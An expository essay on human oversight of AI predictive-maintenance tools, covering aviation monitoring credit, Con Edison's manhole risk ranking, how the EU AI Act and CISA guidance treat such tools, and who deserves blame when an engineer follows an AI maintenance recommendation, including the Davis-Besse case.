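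An airline doesn't need this authorisation to add tasks that don't affect airworthiness or to act earlier than the manufacturer recommends. In one of the FAA's examples, an airline replaces a brake with 5% of its wear remaining, although the manufacturer's alert level is 2%. An airline that wants to relax an alert level that its approved maintenance programme depends on must use a system certified for credit and follow a formal reliability process. The FAA thus requires more evidence for reducing maintenance than for adding it, as a sound deferral policy would.

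Suppose, for example, that a model catches 90 of 100 faults and a scheduled inspection catches 80% of faults, whether or not the model catches them. An airline using both would miss two faults, and dropping the inspection would raise that to ten. But an airline using only the inspection would miss 20, so replacing it with the model would halve the number of missed faults. Whether credit makes an aircraft safer therefore depends partly on whether the airline was already using both or only the inspection.

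The approval also creates a way to learn from mistakes. Large airlines must already run a programme that checks how well their maintenance works, and the FAA expects health monitoring to feed into it. Operators without such a programme need a way to tell the FAA and the design approval holder when monitoring missed a fault it was certified to find, or raised an alert that a workshop couldn't confirm.

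The process has been hard to use in practice. Rajamani's *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* describes certification as a barrier to wider use of health monitoring in commercial aviation, partly because the systems span several parts of the aircraft and often include equipment on the ground. Slides titled *Regulatory Aspects For Health Management In Aviation* cite a 2023 paper by IATA, the airlines' trade association, which said that regulators, operators and manufacturers still didn't recognise certified credit. According to the slides, most monitoring supported the existing maintenance programme. IATA has a financial interest in this view because its members would save money from more flexibility, but Rajamani also describes certification as an obstacle.

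Engineers have since written more detailed guidance. SAE International's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025) sets out a process, with a checklist, for matching the integrity of a monitoring system to the harm its failure could do to the aircraft. It covers equipment on the ground as well as on board, which matters because software on the ground can lose or misread the data from even a perfect sensor.

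### Ranking manholes in New York

Electricity companies have used machine learning to decide where to send crews first. Con Edison supplies New York City through underground cables, and damaged insulation can cause fires and explosions in its manholes. Around 2008, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues at Columbia University worked with the company on a model that ranked manholes by their risk of a serious event. The model used cable records and staff notes on past faults.

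For a test in the Bronx, the researchers used data up to mid-2008 and compared the ranking with what happened in 2009. The top 10% of manholes included 44% of those that had a serious event. A manhole in the top tenth was therefore about seven times as likely to have one as a manhole lower down:

(44 / 10) / (56 / 90) ≈ 7.1

The ranking was far less informative about any single manhole. If 1% of all manholes had a serious event in a year (an invented figure), only 4.4% of those in the top tenth of the ranking would have one. A supervisor could reasonably send crews to those manholes first, but could not reasonably assume that a particular one was about to have a serious event.

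Con Edison used the rankings to help set priorities, and its own staff decided what work to do. The other 56% of manholes with serious events ranked outside the top tenth, so the company still needed routine inspections. New York's utility regulator required it to inspect underground structures at least once every five years, so a low rank could delay an inspection but not cancel it.

The model's developers, some of whom worked for Con Edison, measured these results themselves. They tested the model on later events, which makes the figure more credible than a fit to old data would. But the test measured how well the ranking located serious events, not how many fires the programme prevented.

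### When EU law treats a maintenance model as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI. One high-risk category is AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act deals with aircraft and trains separately, through product laws.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, interprets this category. A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It can do so by detecting that equipment needs maintenance or inspection, if neglecting that work could directly lead to physical harm to people or property. The draft's example is an AI system that detects worn parts. The Commission would also limit the category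 to organisations that a government has formally identified as critical. A vendor may not know whether a customer has been identified as critical, but the customer can require high-risk standards in the contract without revealing its status.

Two months later, the EU amended the definition of a safety component through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under its introductory text, AI has a safety function if its provider, usually the developer, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software intended only to improve efficiency or performance doesn't qualify. A vendor that describes an AI model for pumps as a way to cut maintenance costs can therefore argue more easily that the model isn't high-risk than a vendor that promises to prevent explosions.

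The Commission's draft would exclude AI used as a safety component in nuclear energy production from the critical infrastructure category, because separate treaties and laws cover nuclear power. The category could still include AI used as a safety component in a nuclear plant's electricity equipment. A model protecting the main transformer might therefore be high-risk under the Act while one monitoring a reactor coolant pump wouldn't be, although the pump matters more to nuclear safety.

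### Does an advisory tool fall outside?

According to the European Commission, a provider can't avoid high-risk status just by requiring a person to approve a system's output, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. This applies even if the model only advises and an engineer makes the decision. A provider may claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but it has to show that the system's role is that limited.

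Many of the Commission's examples are nevertheless favourable to advisory tools.

| AI system in the draft | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on critical grid functions, such as shutdown | Yes | No detailed reason |
| Predictive maintenance for roads | No | It is one precaution among several and isn't essential |
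| Predictive maintenance for gas pipelines | No | Existing safety systems still work independently |
| Warnings of grid outages | No | It adds to the operator's options and doesn't act by itself |

The two grid examples are hard to reconcile because both systems detect anomalies and inform a person, yet the Commission classes only one as high-risk. The boundary is even less clear in a third example, where AI finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check. The Commission says this AI has no direct safety function because it enriches the operator's decision-making. That is close to the argument that a tool falls outside the high-risk category when a human makes the decision.

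The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings also leaves out missed warnings. The Commission notes that a wrong warning wouldn't create an outage. But a missed warning could contribute to one if operators had stopped looking for signs of trouble themselves. Students often made this error of omission in the cockpit experiments.

The Commission considers whether backup systems would catch a fault that the model missed. Its gas pipeline example is not high-risk because the existing safety systems work independently. Suppose a gas company that has been inspecting a pipe every five years buys such a model and extends the interval to ten. The safety valves still work, but the inspections, which also made the model less critical, now happen half as often. If the company had also changed the tool's intended purpose in a way that made it high-risk, the Act could treat the company as the provider,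 with the developer's duties as well as its own.

The argument that advisory tools fall outside the high-risk category is therefore much stronger for a model that adds work than for one that replaces an inspection. A company that wants to rely on this argument should keep evidence of the other safeguards and recheck them whenever it cuts maintenance. It should also expect the category's limits to change, because the Commission wrote the draft before the EU amended the definition. The companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explains that the guidelines won't be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

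### What the Act asks for, and when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, spot malfunctions, disregard or reverse what it recommends, and, where appropriate, stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much, especially when it gives recommendations.

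A provider might be able to claim that it had met the duty on automation bias just by putting a warning on the screen. The evidence on training and warnings suggests that a warning alone would do little to prevent errors of omission. A better design would show an engineer the raw temperature trend before the diagnosis, but Article 14 doesn't specifically require that order.

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the AI, which the Act calls the deployer. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Authority" is important here. An engineer who needs a manager's permission to reject a deferral may be well trained and still unable to oversee the system. The deployer must also:

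- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for maintenance. If an engineer defers a repair for 18 months, the company could legally delete the log of the recommendation before anyone opens the machine. But it can keep the log until it has the as-found result.

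These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk under the separate product laws. The European Union says it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

If a provider lawfully places one unit of an AI system on the EU market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. A pump-maintenance model first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without the oversight features in Article 14. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new pump data would count as a significant change, so buyers should specify in the contract what happens if it does.

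### Guidance from cyber security agencies

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), is voluntary and applies across sectors. It states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

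The agencies don't specify which human is responsible. They advise companies to define the roles of data owners, model developers and users, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. They think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for this equipment. For tools that only recommend maintenance, they suggest sending the advice through the company's existing process for approving changes. They want more caution with AI that directly influences controls, because a problem could escalate before an operator notices it.

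Their advice on falling back to manual operation is more specific. A company should set performance limits below which it stops using the AI, and its emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace it. Staff should practise checking the AI's output with other instruments and with their own senses, so that they keep the skills they would need without the AI.

A fallback also needs enough people. Suppose software monitors 1,000 pumps and a manual check takes 15 minutes per pump. If the software failed and each pump needed a weekly check, the checks would take 250 hours a week, which is the work of more than six full-time employees. A company that had kept only two people for the job couldn't carry out its written fallback. The agencies warn about lost skills but don't suggest a minimum number of staff.

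They do ask operators to know how many false alarms to expect and how that number compares with the base rate of real faults. Their worked example is less careful. A fictional company wants to use AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. The example calls for reliable failure detection, but none of its success measures counts missed failures. A company that copied it could meet its cost target by doing too little maintenance and not find out until a generator broke down.

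CISA and its partners also advise buyers to require vendors to report any signs they find that an AI product can give improper advice. Such a clause would be useful in almost any maintenance contract. If one utility discovers that a model mistakes blocked coolers for worn bearings, all other customers need to know before they next defer a cooler inspection.

### What would work in a nuclear plant

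Aviation's distinction between monitoring that adds maintenance work and monitoring that replaces it would transfer well to nuclear plants. A plant could let a model freely trigger extra vibration readings, but require separate approval before the model's predictions replace any inspection. It could also list inspections that no prediction may replace. Reporting missed faults and unconfirmed alerts to the vendor would help other plants that use the same model.

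The main obstacle is a shortage of evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an airline has 2,000 identical pumps and each develops a certain fault once every 20 years. The airline will have about 100 such faults a year, while a nuclear plant with six similar pumps will have about one every three years. The detection target in the British weld proposal requires 29 cases, which the airline could collect in about four months and the plant in about 97 years.

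Pooling records would help, because if all 94 US reactors had six such pumps each, they would together have 29 faults in about a year. But the pumps come from different makers and work in different water, so a model that performs well across the group could still do badly at one site. Aircraft systems also tend to run on every flight, which gives airlines data from real operation. Even pooled pump records would contain little evidence of how a standby pump runs in an accident.

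Some components in a nuclear plant are also hard to reach for manual checks. When an airline loses its monitoring data, a technician can often do the old manual check before the next flight. But if a sensor on a component inside the reactor building fails soon after an outage, technicians might have to wait more than a year to inspect the component. A plant that wants credit for monitoring such a component would need a second, independent sensor or a plan to shut down early. Circulating water pumps are easier because technicians can reach them while the reactor is running.

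Aviation's lessons come from a high-risk industry, where an accident can kill hundreds of people. But an airline can keep a doubtful aircraft on the ground, where a failed pump is unlikely to hurt anyone. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down and needs cooling, possibly from the pump that is in doubt. Con Edison's method doesn't suit that pump or a component nobody can reach. It would fit better where a plant has to decide which of hundreds of similar, accessible motors outside its safety systems to inspect first.

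## When it is fair to hold the reviewer responsible

Safety laws mostly settle which organisation answers for a maintenance decision. They don't settle whether the engineer who accepted the AI's advice deserves blame. Suppose the warm bearing seizes 20 days into its deferral, and investigators find the system engineer's judgement attached to the work order. A colleague who calls the engineer "responsible" could mean any of four things:

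- The engineer was causally involved, because the decision contributed to the failure. So did the work of the technician who fitted the thermometer.
- The engineer is accountable, and has to explain the decision to someone entitled to ask.
- The engineer is liable, and has to pay or accept a legal penalty. For a ruined pump, the licensee usually bears the loss.
- The engineer is blameworthy, having done something wrong when it was reasonable to expect better.

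A person can be accountable without being blameworthy. If a plant defers maintenance on 100 pumps and each deferral has a true 4% chance of ending in failure, about four pumps will fail even if every decision was sound. The managers who approved those four deferrals should still explain their decisions, since nobody can tell which failures were bad luck until the decisions are reviewed.

### Responsibility gaps

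Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is rightly responsible. He holds that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has this knowledge and control because the manual specifies what the machine will do. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible instead. But a programmer can't read what a neural network has learned. If the network also keeps learning in use, neither the programmer nor the operator can predict its behaviour, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either for its mistakes.

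Matthias's argument only partly fits advisory maintenance tools, because a plant can use a model that has stopped learning and an engineer often has days to check its advice. In a footnote, he dismisses the obvious remedy of having an expert verify every output and take responsibility for it. His example there is a lung cancer detector meant for places that have no expert.

Nuclear plants do have experts, so the remedy can work if those experts can actually check the output. Matthias also warns that supervision may be impossible for economic reasons, which could happen at a plant that doesn't replace its retiring engineers.

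### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the injustice of blaming someone who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. They had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Managers had let a recurring filter problem continue, and workers had been told to test valves in a way that saved time and money. A presidential commission described systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Newspapers focused on the operators.

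Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that designers, managers and regulators, who also had control, received less of the blame. She contrasts the case with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't see that it had malfunctioned, investigators had spent months on the case before it became widely known, and the press blamed the computer. She concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely when an accident is publicised immediately and the operator could see some of the trouble but lacked the information or authority to correct it.

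A maintenance reviewer can easily end up in that position. The log will record that the engineer saw the warm bearing, but may not record that the model's 4% was poorly calibrated. A vendor's contract can make matters worse if it says the user must verify every recommendation, because any mistake by the model then counts as the user's failure to verify. Elish describes much the same effect in autopilot certification, which treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot enough time to take over, so that only the pilot can be at fault.

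Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how often investigators blame the wrong person. She writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for people to remain in control in a sense that justifies holding them responsible. They developed these conditions for autonomous weapons but intended them to apply more widely.

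Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. In one of their examples, an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it failed this condition even when its answers were right. A pump model that had learned to recognise summer instead of a diffuser fault would fail in the same way.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold that person responsible for its effects. In one military example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could happen at a plant if the vendor's developers knew that their model's training data included hardly any diffuser faults,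 while the engineer responsible for the pump believed the model covered them. Both the developers and the engineer could be conscientious, and a sentence in the vendor's handover document about how scarce those faults were in the data might prevent the problem.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think users have a duty to check a system before they depend on it, at least when they won't be able to check it later. Designers must make that check reasonably easy. A maintenance reviewer can't do the check unless the plant allows time for it and the vendor answers questions.

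Determining when a real system meets these conditions is harder. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law. The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found no consistent view of which conditions are essential, although 17 of the publications it covered mentioned tracing and 12 mentioned tracking.

### When oversight makes a bad tool look safe

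In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require or recommend a human check on government algorithms, such as those used in courts and welfare offices. He concludes from the research that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. The policies then cause harm by making faulty tools seem safe enough to adopt, and by letting vendors and agencies push accountability onto the junior staff who operate them. Green thus explains how a rule can determine, before any accident, who will receive the kind of blame Elish describes.

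Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. Green would reject an untrustworthy algorithm even if a person checked its results.

His pessimism applies less to pump maintenance, because a system engineer can measure vibration, while a judge can't measure whether a defendant will reoffend. The demand for evidence still makes sense for maintenance, and planted cases could provide that evidence.

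### Do existing duties close the gap?

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that people who use a machine for their own purposes take responsibility for it before it does anything, and that professional and organisational duties cover the rest. An engineer must have good grounds for a judgement, and a licensee must choose, test and monitor its tools. On this view, whoever decides to rely on an unpredictable model is responsible for that decision.

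Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a military version of this view. In this version, commanders keep enough control over autonomous weapons if they follow NATO's procedures for selecting targets, because a commander who uses a weapon in conditions it isn't suited to is then clearly at fault. They agree that established roles and duties help to make people responsible, but they object that a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without enabling them to understand it.

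The view that no gap exists is persuasive about accountability, since a plant can always name someone who must explain a decision. It is also largely right about liability, which laws and contracts can assign without finding anyone at fault. But if the licensee tested the model properly, the engineer checked its advice and the bearing failed from a hidden defect, there may be no one to blame. Matthias himself notes that societies already spread the cost of such accidents through insurance and taxes.

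Sometimes someone did something wrong, but investigators can't determine who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that identifying the person becomes harder as systems grow more complex. A plant should worry most about cases where each person reasonably believed that someone else was checking, because the same thing can soon happen again.

### Five conditions for fair blame

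Matthias's requirements of knowledge and free choice lead to five practical conditions. To know that advice is wrong, a reviewer needs the relevant information, the competence to interpret it and enough time to do so. To act on that knowledge, the reviewer needs real authority to refuse the advice and must not face a penalty for refusing. Stein similarly asks who has the skills, the mandate and the mental engagement to catch an AI's error.

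Whether the reviewer had enough time is the easiest condition to verify. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer receives 40 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes 20 minutes. The engineer can check at most 24. If one of the other 16 is wrong, the person who set the workload is more responsible than the engineer, provided the engineer chose sensibly which ones to check. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

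Penalties for refusal can be subtle. A contractor may worry about the next contract, or an engineer may have to defend every refusal to the manager whose outage it delays. Such pressure reduces blame more when it is severe, but less when the reviewer could foresee serious harm. Fear of an awkward meeting wouldn't excuse an engineer who approved deferring maintenance while believing it could endanger people.

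Reviewers can also be at fault for failing to meet a condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is to blame for starting to drink. Similarly, an engineer who skipped the training on a new model can't plead ignorance of what the training covered. If the plant cancelled the training, whoever cancelled it is to blame instead.

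Even when all five conditions hold, one mistake is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose careful engineers miss 20% of wrong recommendations, careless ones miss 80%, and one engineer in ten is careless (these figures are also invented). After one miss, the chance that the engineer is careless is:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

After one miss, the engineer is still more likely to be careful than careless. A second miss in a row would raise the chance of carelessness to 64%, if the two misses were independent. Investigators should therefore check what the engineer did, such as whether they opened the oil report, before inferring anything from the result.

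### Four cases

Suppose an engineer accepts a prediction that a pump is healthy, and the pump then fails. It is fair to blame the engineer if the data showed vibration rising for a month, the engineer had time to check and nobody discouraged checking. Blame would be unfair if every available reading came from the same stuck thermometer and the plant had refused to pay for an independent check. Most real cases will fall between these examples, and the judgment will depend heavily on how easily the engineer could have obtained evidence against the prediction.

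An engineer who rejects a correct alert will look worse in hindsight because the log shows a dismissed warning, but 85% of alerts were false at the middle threshold in the earlier example. An engineer who took a portable reading, found it normal and recorded that as the reason did the job properly. It is fair to hold an engineer partly responsible for dismissing the alert without opening the trend, but whoever left the threshold at a level that overwhelmed the team with alerts shares the blame.

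Engineers seldom deserve blame for acting on a false alert, because at that threshold most well-judged inspections will find nothing wrong with the pump. A manager who criticises them for those inspections is penalising caution and will teach them to defer more inspections. Criticism is fairer if an engineer ordered a $150,000 repair without first ordering the $20,000 inspection that would have shown it was unnecessary. Even then, the engineer may have trusted a displayed 90% because nobody had told them the model's track record.

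If the software never showed the alert, the reviewer had nothing to accept or reject, and it is unfair to blame them for missing the fault. The people to question are those who chose the threshold, left the fault out of the training data or let a sorting tool mark the condition report as minor. The exception is a reviewer who had a separate duty to look, such as a weekly check of raw trends, or who heard the pump grinding and did nothing. A daily log that reads "no alerts, reviewed" can give the false impression that the engineer examined pumps that the software never displayed.

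### Davis-Besse: who answered for a postponed inspection

Official records describe in unusual detail how responsibility for a deferred inspection at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was divided, although no AI was involved. In early 2001, staff at another plant found cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the reactor vessel's lid. Such a crack could let a nozzle break off and release reactor coolant. In August, the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, under which the most vulnerable plants were to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting.

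Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its refuelling outage at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but accepted a compromise date of 16 February. In early March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity beside it. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel liner less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's pressure.

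The cavity had been growing for years before the extra weeks of operation. The plant had repeatedly postponed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. It had also restarted after its 2000 outage with boric acid still on the lid. The NRC's lessons-learned task force described another missed sign, rust-coloured particles that clogged the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to change them about every other day instead of monthly.

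FirstEnergy's own root-cause report in 2002 found that management had focused on production and done the minimum needed to satisfy regulations. The NRC's inspector general concluded that year that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the company's financial losses, and that its staff had demanded something close to proof of danger before they would order a shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed the criticism. NRC staff had supported their decision with a risk estimate, which was the closest thing in the case to a model's recommendation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found flaws in that estimate.

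| Who | Official finding or accusation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Operated with leaking coolant and gave the NRC false information | A $5.45 million fine, a $28 million agreement to avoid prosecution and a two-year shutdown |
| Engineering manager | Helped to mislead the NRC about past inspections | Convicted in 2007; probation, four months' home confinement and a $7,500 fine |
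| System engineer | Helped to mislead the NRC about past inspections | Convicted in 2008; probation and a $4,500 fine |
| Contractor | Accused of the same | Acquitted |
| NRC | Missed warning signs and accepted the delay on weak grounds | Criticism and internal reforms |

The courts convicted no senior executive. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the system engineer had raised the problem and become a scapegoat. Elish's concept partly fits, since two employees received criminal records while the people who set the plant's priorities did not. But the company paid far more than they did, and juries convicted the two men of misleading the regulator, not of choosing the outage date.

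The system engineer couldn't shut the reactor down, so it would have been unfair to blame him alone for the deferral. But he controlled what he told others about the lid's condition. A reviewer who can't set the schedule still has a duty to describe the equipment honestly, and pressure from managers is a weaker excuse for making a false statement than for failing to change the schedule.

The manager's case was harder to judge. The NRC had barred him from the industry for five years, but in 2009 a panel of its own administrative judges overturned the ban because agency staff hadn't proved that he knew the statements were false. The criminal jury was also allowed to convict him for deliberately avoiding the truth, a ground NRC staff hadn't relied on. Even after years of proceedings, the jury and the panel could disagree about what he knew. A locked record of what a manager saw before approving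 a deferral would make it much easier to determine what the manager knew.

### Giving each role a stated share

A plant can avoid some of these disputes by writing down who is responsible for what before anything fails. The table shows one way to divide responsibility for the warm bearing. The model owner is the plant employee in charge of the software's settings and performance.

| Role | Answers for | Needs in return |
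|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | An honest judgement based on the evidence, including any doubts | Time, independent measurements and freedom to refuse |
| Manager | Accepting the risk of a deferral, setting workloads and protecting people who refuse | The reviewer's reasons and the model's track record |
| Model owner | Alert thresholds, calibration checks and a current list of faults the model can't detect | As-found results and authority to withdraw the model |
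| Vendor | Accurate information about training data and known weaknesses, and prompt warnings about errors found elsewhere | Reports of missed faults and false alerts |

The last column matters as much as the middle one, because people can't fairly be held responsible for a task they had no means of doing. The manager shouldn't also be the model owner, because a manager under pressure to finish an outage could raise the alert threshold to suppress inconvenient alerts.

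Blame does not have to be divided among the parties at fault, as financial liability for a loss does. If the vendor concealed a weakness and the engineer skipped a required vibration reading, each is fully to blame for their own failure. If blame were divided, a plant could reduce each person's responsibility to a tenth by collecting ten signatures.

Suppose investigators find that the bearing seized because it came from a new supplier whose bearings were not covered by the model's training data. They can ask whether the vendor had stated which bearings the data covered, whether the model owner had passed that on, and whether the reviewer had checked the repair history. If all three had done their part and the manager approved the deferral anyway, the manager has the most to explain. If the vendor refused to disclose what the data covered, the model owner should not have allowed the model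 to be used for deferrals.
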